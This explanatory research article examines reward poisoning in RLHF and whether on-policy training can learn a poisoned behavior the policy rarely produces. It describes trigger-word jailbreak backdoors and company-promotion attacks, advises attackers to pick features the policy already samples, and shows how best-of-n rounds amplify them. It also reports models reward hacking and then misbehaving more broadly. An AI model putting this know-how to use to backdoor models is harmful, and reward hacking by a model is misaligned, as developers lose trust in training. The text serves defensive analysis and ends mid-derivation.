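# Reachability in reward poisoning: whether on-policy training can learn a behavior the policy rarely produces

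## How a corrupted reward is supposed to reach the model

Reward poisoning is an attack on the training of language models. Developers of chat models commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict those comparisons, and then train the chat model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. An attacker who can alter some of the comparisons can therefore get the chat model rewarded for behavior that nobody else asked for, such as praising one company's products or complying with dangerous requests whenever a secret word appears in the prompt.

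In the classic form of this training, the chat model learns only from answers it has just written, so a corrupted score that favors some behavior has no effect until the behavior appears in one of those answers. Reachability is whether the behavior appears often enough for training to reinforce it.

### From written examples to a trained policy

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) still uses that recipe to teach the subject.

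Reinforcement learning starts from a language model that has learned to continue text from the internet. Given a prompt $x$, the model assigns every possible response $y$ a probability, $\pi(y \mid x)$, and answers by drawing one response at random according to those probabilities. In the literature, the language model under training is called a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions in this way.

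Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. People write example responses, and developers train the policy to imitate them by minimizing $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ for each example. This loss is large when the policy gives the written response $y$ a low probability. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

Next the developers collect preference pairs. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, and a person judges which is better. About 40 OpenAI contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time on some 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. They agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Such honest disagreement makes a single malicious label somewhat harder to spot, because it looks much like the other labels that people dispute.

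The pairs then train the reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. For each pair the developers minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big).$$

For a prompt $x$, a person chose the response $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives each response a score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a person would choose $y_c$, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two points.

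This loss doesn't record why a person chose a response. If the chosen response in a few hundred pairs always names the same company and otherwise resembles the rejected one, the reward model can easily lower the loss by giving higher scores to responses that name the company. Naming the company is then a poisoned reward feature, meaning a property of a prompt or response that the reward model has learned to reward from corrupted data.

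Last comes policy optimization, where the policy trains to raise its score without drifting too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The subscript $y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$ means that the average is over responses sampled from the policy itself, which is the most important detail for what follows. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy, normally from the end of SFT. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly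 it is penalized. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. According to Lambert, developers who train reasoning models now often switch it off.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ merely rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The reward multiplies whatever probability the response had at the start. Suppose that a poisoned feature adds $5\beta$ to the score and that the responses do not otherwise differ in reward. The odds of the feature then rise about 148-fold. A behavior that the starting policy shows once in a thousand responses would appear in roughly 13% of them, while one that it shows once in $10^{17}$ would stay out of sight. The formula gives the ideal end point,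 though, and a real training run gets only as close to it as its own samples allow.

### What the attacker controls

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) cast the attacker as one of the annotators, who write prompts and mark the better of two model responses. The malicious annotator writes prompts that ask for something harmful, adds a secret word, and marks the more harmful response as better. The secret word is a prompt trigger, so the poisoned reward applies only when the word is present. Otherwise, the reward model scores responses as it should.

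*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker more control. Developers often train on public preference datasets, and a contributor can add entire pairs, writing the responses as well as the label. Each added pair set a response that mentioned a particular company or group, favorably or unfavorably, against one that did not mention it or had the opposite slant. The poisoning rate, meaning the share of a dataset that the attacker has altered or added, was about 1% for one set of preference pairs and 4.6% for the other. The attacks used no trigger, and the reward model learned to reward an output feature, a property of the response itself, whatever the prompt.

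Neither attacker writes the responses used in policy optimization. The policy generates new text and the reward model scores it, so a false label can affect the policy only through what the reward model has already learned. Rando and Tramèr give this as a reason to expect RLHF to be harder to poison than SFT, and in their experiments corrupting the reward model was easier than using it to change the policy.

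The attacker's influence over the prompts also depends on where the developer gets them. Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the prompts from the preference data during policy optimization. Ouyang and colleagues instead used 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers for that stage, without human labels. A hired annotator could not have inserted a trigger into that set by labeling pairs, though a customer could have.

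Researchers measure the outcome by the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained policy shows the attacker's behavior. This rate can be zero even when the reward model is badly corrupted.

### Learning from sampled responses and from fixed text

Training is on-policy when the current policy writes the responses that the developers score and train on. Offline training uses text that already exists, and SFT is the simplest case. If an SFT example contains a phrase to which the policy gives a probability of one in a million, the loss on that phrase is high and the update pushes strongly to make it more likely. In on-policy training, the same phrase will be missing from almost every batch.

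The simplest on-policy update makes this visible. Given $B$ sampled responses, the developer changes the policy's parameters $\phi$ in the direction

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i) - b\big)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the change in parameters that makes response $y_i$ more probable and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average score. Responses that beat the baseline become more likely and the rest less likely. A response outside the batch has no term in the sum, so its score, however high, contributes nothing. Four methods recur in the poisoning literature, three of them on-policy.

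Best-of-n training, which Lambert covers as rejection sampling, is the easiest to follow. The policy writes $n$ responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring one. Baumgärtner and colleagues drew 32 responses per prompt and ran three rounds. The learning step is ordinary imitation, so poisoning the reward can only change which of the policy's own responses it imitates.

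Rando and Tramèr also attacked proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT. PPO trains an additional model to predict the score a response will get, and uses the gap between the actual and predicted scores to decide whether to make the response more or less likely. It also limits these changes. Once a token in a well-scored response has become more likely than it was when the batch was sampled by more than a set ratio, the objective gives no further incentive to raise its probability on that batch. The developer typically takes one to four update steps on a batch and then samples a new one, so a rewarded behavior has to keep appearing in the samples to keep becoming more likely.

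Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the additional model. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm judges each by its distance from the group's average score, divided by the spread of scores in the group. A fixed bonus for some feature therefore has no effect if every response in the group has the feature or if none does. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves GRPO out of its experiments on the grounds that GRPO uses rule-based rewards, such as a check on a mathematical answer, where no human labels exist for an attacker to corrupt. But according to Lambert, GRPO works with either a rule-based check or a reward model. The protection therefore comes from the rule-based check, and a developer who runs GRPO with a poisoned reward model does not have it.

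Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the offline method of the four. It needs no separate reward model and draws no samples. It trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

which falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. An attacker who has planted a response in the pairs has planted it in the policy's training text, and it does not matter whether the policy would ever have written it. (Some developers describe preference pairs as "on-policy" when the model about to undergo DPO wrote some of the responses. Those responses still stay fixed while the policy changes.)

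Training recipes now combine these methods. Lambert describes DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 as going through large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems, then a round of best-of-n selection and fine-tuning, then more reinforcement learning that uses both checkable rewards and reward models for general preferences. In such a recipe, a poisoned reward model can affect the stages where it scores sampled responses, and the policy entering those stages already differs somewhat from the one that wrote the preference data.

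### A string, a company and a longer answer

An attacker might teach a reward model to give a bonus for any of three output features: a particular string of twelve random letters somewhere in the response, a mention of a certain soft-drink company, or greater length. The first is an invented extreme case. The second is close to what Baumgärtner and colleagues tested. For the third, Wang and colleagues flipped selected preference labels so that the reward model favored longer responses. The comparison here assumes that the attack on the reward model has worked perfectly in all three cases and that the bonus is the same.

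Two quantities decide what happens next. The sampling rate is the probability that the policy's response to a training prompt shows the behavior the attacker wants. Prompt coverage is the share of training prompts that contain the prompt trigger, if the attack has one, or that invite the wanted behavior. If a run samples $N$ responses, a fraction $c$ of them to covered prompts, and the sampling rate on those prompts is $s$, then the reward model gets to pay for the wanted behavior about

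$$N \times c \times s$$

times before the policy has begun to change. If either $c$ or $s$ is zero, so is the product, and the poisoned score never enters an update.

One of the datasets that Baumgärtner and colleagues used has about 39,000 training prompts, so sampling 32 responses to each gives about 1.2 million per round. A reward for length is the easy case because every prompt allows a longer answer. By definition, about half of the responses to a prompt are longer than its median response, so some 600,000 responses in the first round already have at least a little of the rewarded feature.

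How often the policy mentions the company depends on the prompts. Suppose 2% of them concern food, parties or advertising, and the policy names the company in one in a hundred of its answers to those. That gives around 250 rewarded mentions in a round. A dataset of only programming questions might give none with the same policy and reward model.

The policy is very unlikely to produce the string by sampling. There are about $9.5 \times 10^{16}$ strings of twelve lower-case letters, so even if the policy put one random string of that length into every response, the chance of producing the right one in a round would be about one in 76 billion. The sampling rate is not exactly zero, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, but it is effectively zero over any run a developer could afford.

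A prompt trigger adds a condition on the other factor, $c$. Even if the policy sometimes produces the behavior the attacker wants, $c$ is zero when the trigger never occurs in a training prompt, and the poisoned reward never takes effect. Rando and Tramèr's attack therefore depends heavily on the annotator's prompts being reused in policy optimization.

In the disputed cases the product is small but not zero, and experiments have to determine how large it must be. On one view, on-policy training cannot learn what the policy does not sample, so a reward for such behavior has no effect however thoroughly the attacker has corrupted the reward model. Rando and Tramèr hold a milder version of this view, attributing part of RLHF's resistance to small poisoning attacks to the attacker's inability to manipulate the model's generations directly.

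On the other view, rarity is weak protection, because an occasional behavior can earn enough reward to become slightly more common, and then earn more. Baumgärtner and colleagues agree, concluding from their experiments that reinforcement learning amplifies the poisoned pattern from round to round.

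## The case that unsampled behavior cannot be learned

The argument starts from the formula that a developer uses to decide how to change the policy. Leave out the KL penalty for now and fix a single prompt $x$. The policy's average reward is a sum over every response it could write:

$$J(\phi)=\sum_y \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

The rewards do not depend on the parameters $\phi$. The gradient of $J$, meaning the direction in which a small change to $\phi$ raises it fastest, is therefore $\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(y\mid x)$. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the sum turns into an average over the policy's own responses. Subtracting a constant baseline $b$ from every reward leaves this average unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to one and so $\sum_y \pi\,\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\sum_y \pi = 0$. The result is the policy gradient:

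$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big].$$

A reward enters this formula only as the weight on a response that the policy produces. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, likewise describes the reward as the weight on a direction that makes the sampled response more likely.

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so developers estimate the average from samples, as in the batch update given earlier. REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm and the ancestor of PPO and GRPO, uses a single sample. As *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes it, the developer draws one response from the current policy and updates on that alone. Whether the update uses one response or a batch, a response that the policy never draws contributes nothing, whatever its reward. The same problem occurs outside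 language modeling. In *Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning* (2020), a network earned one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Very few possible attempts are correct, so most samples produce an update of exactly zero.

It is tempting to blame the small number of samples, but Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that unlimited sampling would not remove the obstacle. They studied softmax policies, which give each response a score (its logit) and turn the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Each response $y$ has a vector $f(y)$ that describes it, and its logit depends on that vector. With the exact gradient, the logit of $y$ changes at the rate

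$$\pi(y)\,A(y)\,\|f(y)\|^2+\sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)\,A(z)\,\langle f(z),f(y)\rangle .$$

$A(y)$ is the response's advantage, its reward minus the policy's current average reward. If responses have nothing in common, the inner products $\langle f(z),f(y)\rangle$ are zero and only the first term is left. A response with a probability of one in a million then gets a push a million times weaker than its advantage alone would give it.

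Shang and colleagues were writing about honest mistakes in reward models, but their second proposition fits poisoning exactly. Take a clean reward and a poisoned one that differ only on a set of responses $\mathcal{Z}$, by at most $\Delta_{\mathcal{Z}}$. Train two copies of the same starting policy, one on each reward, for a time $T$ (roughly the learning rate times the number of updates). The two copies stay within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, measured as the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of responses, provided that the starting policy satisfies

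$$\pi_0(\mathcal{Z})\le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta_{\mathcal{Z}}\,e^{10B^2T}},$$

where $B$ is the length of the longest vector $f(y)$. With $B$ and $\Delta_{\mathcal{Z}}$ equal to 1 and $\varepsilon$ equal to 0.01, the poisoned responses must start below about one in a million when $T$ is 1, and below about four in a hundred billion when $T$ is 2. So this is a strong guarantee for short training and quickly becomes a useless one for long training.

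Shang and colleagues also ran a relevant experiment, with less encouraging results. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each and tested which measure of a reward model's accuracy best predicted the outcome. Giving less weight to mistakes on improbable responses did not consistently improve the prediction. This is a rough test, because ordinary mistakes occur on all kinds of responses, while an attacker's bonus applies to only one kind.

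### How a rare feature grows

A simpler model gives the actual delay. Suppose that the only thing the policy decides is whether its response has the poisoned feature. It does so with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the single parameter, and the feature adds a bonus $\Delta$ to the reward. The average reward is $p\Delta$ plus a constant, and the derivative of $\sigma(\theta)$ is $p(1-p)$. Gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore gives

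$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\eta\,\Delta\,p(1-p),$$

with $t$ counting updates. This is a special case of a result that Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, use for any number of options: each option's logit moves by its probability times the gap between its reward and the average.

To see what happens to the probability itself, multiply by $p(1-p)$ again. While $p$ is small, $dp/dt\approx\eta\Delta p^2$. One factor of $p$ is there because the policy has to sample the feature for the reward to count. The other is there because a given change in $\theta$ moves a small probability by a proportionally small amount. The solution is

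$$\frac{1}{p(t)}=\frac{1}{p_0}-\eta\Delta t ,$$

where $p_0$ is the starting rate, and the feature takes off after about $1/(\eta\Delta p_0)$ updates.

With $\eta\Delta = 1$, a feature that starts at 1% reaches 2% after 50 updates and about 10% after 90, then rises steeply at around 100. Solving the equation without the small-$p$ approximation puts the feature in half of all responses after 108 updates. The value of $\eta\Delta$ is arbitrary, and at 0.1 each of these counts would be ten times larger.

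A feature that starts at 0.01% needs about 10,000 updates to be learned. It reaches 0.02% after 5,000 updates and 1% after 9,900, and the rest of its growth happens in the last hundred or so. A developer who stopped at update 1,000 would find the feature at 0.011% and could reasonably conclude that the attack had failed.

GRPO largely prevents an attacker from using a bigger bonus $\Delta$ to shorten the delay caused by a low starting rate. Suppose that one response in a group of $G$ has the feature and that the rewards do not otherwise differ. The group's average reward is then $\Delta/G$ plus a constant, and its standard deviation is $\Delta\sqrt{G-1}/G$. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so the response gets a weight of $\sqrt{G-1}$ whatever the size of the bonus. The average push on $\theta$ becomes about $p\sqrt{G-1}$, which still depends on $p$ but no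 longer on $\Delta$.

The one-feature model also leaves out competition between responses, which can make a rare behavior much slower to learn. Mei and colleagues give an example with three options that have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the policy starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% on them, it gets close to the best option within 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it takes more than 7,000 updates, even with exact gradients. The second-best option is then more likely than the best one, so it grows first and raises the average reward until the best option has almost no advantage left. Shang and colleagues proved that this delay can be arbitrarily long when the best option starts out rare enough.

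How much competition an attacker faces depends on the behavior. Complying with a dangerous request replaces the refusal the policy would otherwise have written, so compliance competes directly with refusal if refusals also score well. Naming a soft drink doesn't have this problem, because a good answer can include the name and still be good.

Measurements on language models support the equation only loosely. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports that earlier experiments in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) had shown that the starting frequency of a reward hack, a way of earning reward without doing the task, helps predict when the hack takes over. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva then collected 325 reinforcement learning runs in which small Qwen3 models solved programming problems under a grader with a known loophole, and recorded the first step at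 which at least half of the samples exploited it. A higher starting rate did not reliably mean an earlier takeover, and repeated runs of the same recipe took off at different times. Some of this is expected, because the equation holds the learning rate and everything else fixed and the recipes did not. More samples per prompt did lead to earlier takeover, the direction the GRPO calculation predicts.

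### When no sample contains the behavior

The growth equation treats sampling as a smooth flow, but a real run draws whole responses, and the behavior is either in them or not. If each response shows it with probability $p$, the chance that $M$ responses contain no example is

$$(1-p)^M\approx e^{-pM}.$$

$M$ counts only responses to prompts where the behavior could occur, so low prompt coverage shrinks it.

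Three features differ widely in how often they would appear in a million responses. The first is a fixed string of eight random tokens. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that vocabularies usually contain between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a policy that wrote eight tokens at random would produce the right string once in $10^{40}$ attempts on average. The second feature is a rare word that the policy uses in one response in a million, and the third is the name of a company that it mentions in one response in a hundred.

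| Feature | Sampling rate | Expected appearances in a million responses | Chance of no appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random eight-token string | about $10^{-40}$ | about $10^{-34}$ | practically 100% |
| Rare word | $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 37% |
| Company name | $10^{-2}$ | 10,000 | about $10^{-4365}$ |

More than a third of such runs would never sample the rare word, so the reward model could not reward it. The other runs do little better. Suppose that each update averages over 1,000 responses and that $\eta\Delta$ is 1 as before. A single response with the word raises $\theta$ by about 0.001, which raises the word's odds by about 0.1%. Doubling the odds takes about 700 such responses, and at the rate the policy produces the word, that requires drawing about 500 million responses in all.

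A million responses make 1,000 updates of this size, so by the growth equation a feature has to start at roughly 0.1% to take off within the run. One that starts at 0.01% would appear about a hundred times and finish at 0.011%. Real learning rates do not translate neatly into $\eta\Delta$, so these thresholds are illustrative. But at any value that gives small updates, some starting rates are high enough for a feature to appear during the run and too low for it to take off.

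"Cannot be learned" is therefore an overstatement if taken literally. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that, for policies that choose among a fixed list of options, learning from sampled rewards eventually converges on the best option. The bound on the reward shortfall after $t$ training steps shrinks in proportion to $C/t$, but the constant $C$ grows with $1/c^2$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best option has at any point in training. An option that starts at one in a million contributes a factor of at least $10^{12}$. The argument establishes only that no run of a realistic length will learn the behavior.

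Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came close to testing this on a language model. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, with a second language model judging quality, and added a fixed bonus whenever a response had one chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for itself, or a certain format. They tried each feature on instruction-following prompts and on health questions, for eight runs in total. In six runs the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two it never did, and Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the behavior was too rare on those prompts.

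They offer that as a hypothesis, but the experiment gives it some support. The policy did not learn the blessing on the instruction-following prompts, yet learned it faster than any other feature on the health questions. It did not learn the format on the health questions, but did on the instructions, at step 301. The model and the size of the bonus were the same, so the difference must lie in the prompts and in how the policy answers them. A low sampling rate is the obvious candidate, though a feature that lowers the quality score on only one set of prompts would produce the same pattern.

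The size of the bonus mattered less than the growth equation implies. With bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the format feature always took about 140 steps to climb from 20% to 30%. Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute this to how hard the format is for a small model to produce. GRPO's division by the spread of scores would also make the bonus size matter less, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two is responsible.

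If the argument is right, on-policy training should also be unable to remove a behavior it never samples. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) planted a backdoor in an AI agent by poisoning 5% of its SFT data, then trained the agent with GRPO on 200 ordinary retail tasks that did not contain the trigger. The agent's task completion rate rose from 35.4% to 44.6%, and the backdoor worked on 99.7% of triggered tests both before and after GRPO. I would expect this result if the sampling argument is right, but the reward checked only whether the agent finished the task, which a compromised agent can often still do. Training might not have penalized the backdoor even if it had been sampled.

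### What the objective favors and what training finds

The gap between the poisoned objective and the trained policy is easier to see with the KL penalty included, which the argument so far has left out. By the exact solution given earlier, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of the feature by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ if the responses do not otherwise differ in reward. Suppose the feature starts at one in a million and $\Delta/\beta=20$. The multiplier is about 485 million, so the odds become 485 to 1 and the optimal policy shows the feature in 99.8% of its responses. Yet a training run of a million samples has a 37% chance of containing no examples of the feature.

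If the feature is rarer, at one in a hundred million, the optimal policy still shows it 83% of the time, but a million samples have a 99% chance of missing it. With this bonus, any feature with an initial frequency above about two in a billion appears in most of the optimal policy's responses. If the frequency is between that level and one in a million, the attacker has corrupted the objective but will probably gain nothing from it.

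The eight-token string lies outside both. Its odds under the optimal policy are about $5\times10^{-32}$, and $\Delta/\beta$ would have to reach 92 for the optimal policy to produce it half the time. In the limiting case, a response with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero under this objective whatever its reward, as Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*. They show that adding a bonus for varied output doesn't change that.

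Weakening the penalty widens the gap, because a smaller $\beta$ adds rarer rewarded features to the optimal policy without changing how many appear in the first batch. Lambert reports that many developers now switch the penalty off for reasoning models. The optimum then includes every rewarded feature, however unlikely it was at the start, so a defender who looked only at the optimum would greatly overestimate the danger from rare features.

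Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved a result of this kind for Online DPO, a variant of DPO that draws new pairs of responses from the current policy in every round and adds their labels to the training data. Their example has just two possible responses and a starting policy that gives the better one so little probability that the algorithm may never try it. There is then a fixed chance that training stays at least 1/8 short of the best achievable value for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 260 rounds when $\beta$ is 0.02, 134,000 when it is 0.01 and 36 billion when it is 0.005. Xie and colleagues call this kind of sampling passive exploration, since it relies on the policy's own randomness, and *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) also criticizes standard practice for relying on it.

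Xie and colleagues proved that an algorithm with a bonus for exploring needs far fewer labels. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) showed that this saving in labels does not bring a saving in computation. Its central quantity is the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the probability that the optimal policy gives to any response and the probability that the starting policy gives it. For the one-in-a-million feature above, the coefficient is about a million.

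Foster and colleagues construct a problem in which only one hidden response earns the reward. The learner may sample from any policy in a whole family, which gives it more freedom than PPO or GRPO. It still needs a number of samples on the order of the coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling of about $e^{1/(2\beta)}$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The alternatives are to search blindly through the parameters, which takes an amount of work exponential in their number, or to query the reward of a sizable fraction of all possible responses. This is the best formal support for the first view because it covers deliberate as well as ordinary exploration. However, it is a worst-case result about a simple family of policies, and the learner can get responses only by sampling.

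### What the argument takes for granted

The last point is one of four assumptions the argument depends on. None of them is part of the policy gradient, and language model training can violate any of them.

The one-feature model gives the poisoned feature its own parameter, so nothing else the policy learns can change it. A language model uses the same parameters for everything, so rewarding other responses that resemble $y$ can also affect $y$. The second term in Shang and colleagues' formula adds this effect. Suppose $y$ has a probability of one in a million and an advantage of 1, so it contributes $10^{-6}$ to its own logit. Another response with a probability of 10%, the same advantage, and a similarity of just 0.1 to $y$ contributes 0.01, which is ten thousand times as much. Training can therefore make $y$ more common without ever sampling it. If the similarity were negative, the same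 effect would make $y$ even rarer.

There is good evidence of such sharing. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva predicted takeover times with a simulator in which a hack on one programming problem can raise the chance of hacking on others, even where the policy has not yet hacked. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and then predicted the median takeover time in unseen runs of a 4-billion-parameter model, with an average error of 11.3%. Wang, Hao and colleagues found that the bonus took effect sooner when the feature tended to accompany good answers early in training. On the health questions, self-praise was associated with worse answers and took until step 460, while the blessing had almost no association with quality and took until step 68. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, build on an Anthropic study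 in which models that had learned to hack their rewards went on to misbehave in unrelated ways.

The amount of sharing varies, however. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to hack their rewards on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit was harder than expected. It suggests this is because Qwen3 models tend not to carry the habit from one problem to the next, whereas OpenAI's GPT-OSS models do so much more readily after supervised training. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva did see hacking spread in Qwen3 models, but all the problems in each of their environments had the same loophole. So the assumption may be nearly true when a model has to learn the behavior separately for each problem, and badly wrong when a single trick works on all of them.

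The argument, like all of the calculations above, also assumes that the reward model gives the full bonus for the complete behavior and nothing for a near miss. A learned reward model may well give some of the bonus to similar responses, in which case the policy can approach a rare behavior through more common ones.

Another assumption is that no outside text reaches the policy, so that $p_0$ is whatever the starting policy has. A stage of supervised training on examples of the behavior can raise it by orders of magnitude. Even text that does not contain the behavior may do so. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, which they call preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a model on documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it, and found that this could raise or lower how often the model hacked. Reinforcement learning can also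 bring in outside text if the developer trains on responses that another model wrote.

DPO is designed to train on text from outside the policy. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows that, for a simple class of policies, flipping one label shifts the DPO gradient by a fixed amount that does not depend on the policy's current parameters. The shift has no factor of $p$, so it is the same for a rare response as for a common one.

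Lastly, the argument assumes fixed prompts, but $p_0$ is an average over them. Suppose that the policy names a company in one response in a million on its usual training prompts, but in one in a hundred when the prompt is about food. With $\eta\Delta=1$, the one-feature model predicts a takeoff after a million updates. If food prompts come to make up 2% of the training set, the average rate rises to about 0.02% and the predicted takeoff comes after roughly 5,000 updates, with the same policy and reward model. The order of the prompts can also matter. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva used their simulator to choose four orderings of a fixed pool of programming problems. In real training, these delayed the takeover by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings. A developer chose the prompts in their runs, but in Rando and Tramèr's attack the attacker supplies some of them.

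## The case that rarity is weak protection

The sampling argument is about whether the policy would ever produce a given poisoned feature. In a real attack, the attacker chooses the feature and has little reason to choose eight random tokens. An attacker who wants a model to praise a company, run up customers' bills or adopt a certain tone can choose a feature the policy already produces occasionally. A low sampling rate therefore protects the developer only against attackers whose goal requires a behavior the policy rarely produces.

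Training also multiplies small rates. This can take a very long time under the growth equation in the previous section, but other training methods are much faster.

### Repeated selection

Best-of-n training, which fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring of $n$ responses to each prompt, is the easiest method to calculate. Suppose that the policy shows the feature with probability $p$ on every prompt, and that the reward model always scores a response with the feature above a response without it. The chance that none of the $n$ responses has the feature is $(1-p)^n$, and in every other case the top-scoring response has it. If the policy learns to imitate the top-scoring responses exactly, its new rate is

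$$p' = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

With $n=32$, a rate of 1% becomes 27.5% after one round. Putting 27.5% back into the formula gives 99.997% after two.

Each round raises the chance of *not* showing the feature to the $n$-th power, so after $k$ rounds the rate is $1-(1-p)^{n^k}$. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that, in general, $k$ rounds of best-of-$n$ are equivalent to picking the best of $n^k$ responses from the original policy. The three rounds of best-of-32 that Baumgärtner and colleagues used are therefore equivalent to picking the best of 32,768 responses.

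| Starting rate | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27.5% | 99.997% | practically 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.32% | 9.7% | 96% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0032% | 0.10% | 3.2% |

While $p$ is small, each round of best-of-$n$ training multiplies it by about $n$. Growth is much slower under the growth equation because the equation has a factor of $p^2$. In best-of-$n$ training, the policy still has to sample the feature, so one factor of $p$ remains, but the other largely disappears because the developer fine-tunes until the policy reproduces the selected responses.

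A feature that starts at one in a million would reach 65% in a fourth round, after about 5 million sampled responses on the 39,000-prompt dataset from the first section. Under the growth equation with $\eta\Delta=1$ and 1,000 responses per update, the same increase would take about a billion responses. However, the recursion averages over chance variation in the first round. There is a 29% chance that the round's 1.2 million responses contain no example of such a feature, and in that case the round does not make the feature more common.

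The assumptions about $p$ and the reward model both favor the attacker. If the feature appears in half of the responses to 2% of the prompts and never elsewhere, its average rate is also 1%, but selection raises it only to 2%. Further growth would require the policy to generalize the feature to other prompts.

Imperfect reward models can matter even more. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, were studying why models become more likely to agree with users' mistakes, but their theorems hold for any feature. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than $y$. Their result for best-of-n implies, when there are no ties, that

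$$p' = p \cdot n \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[U(y)^{n-1} \mid y \text{ has the feature}\big].$$

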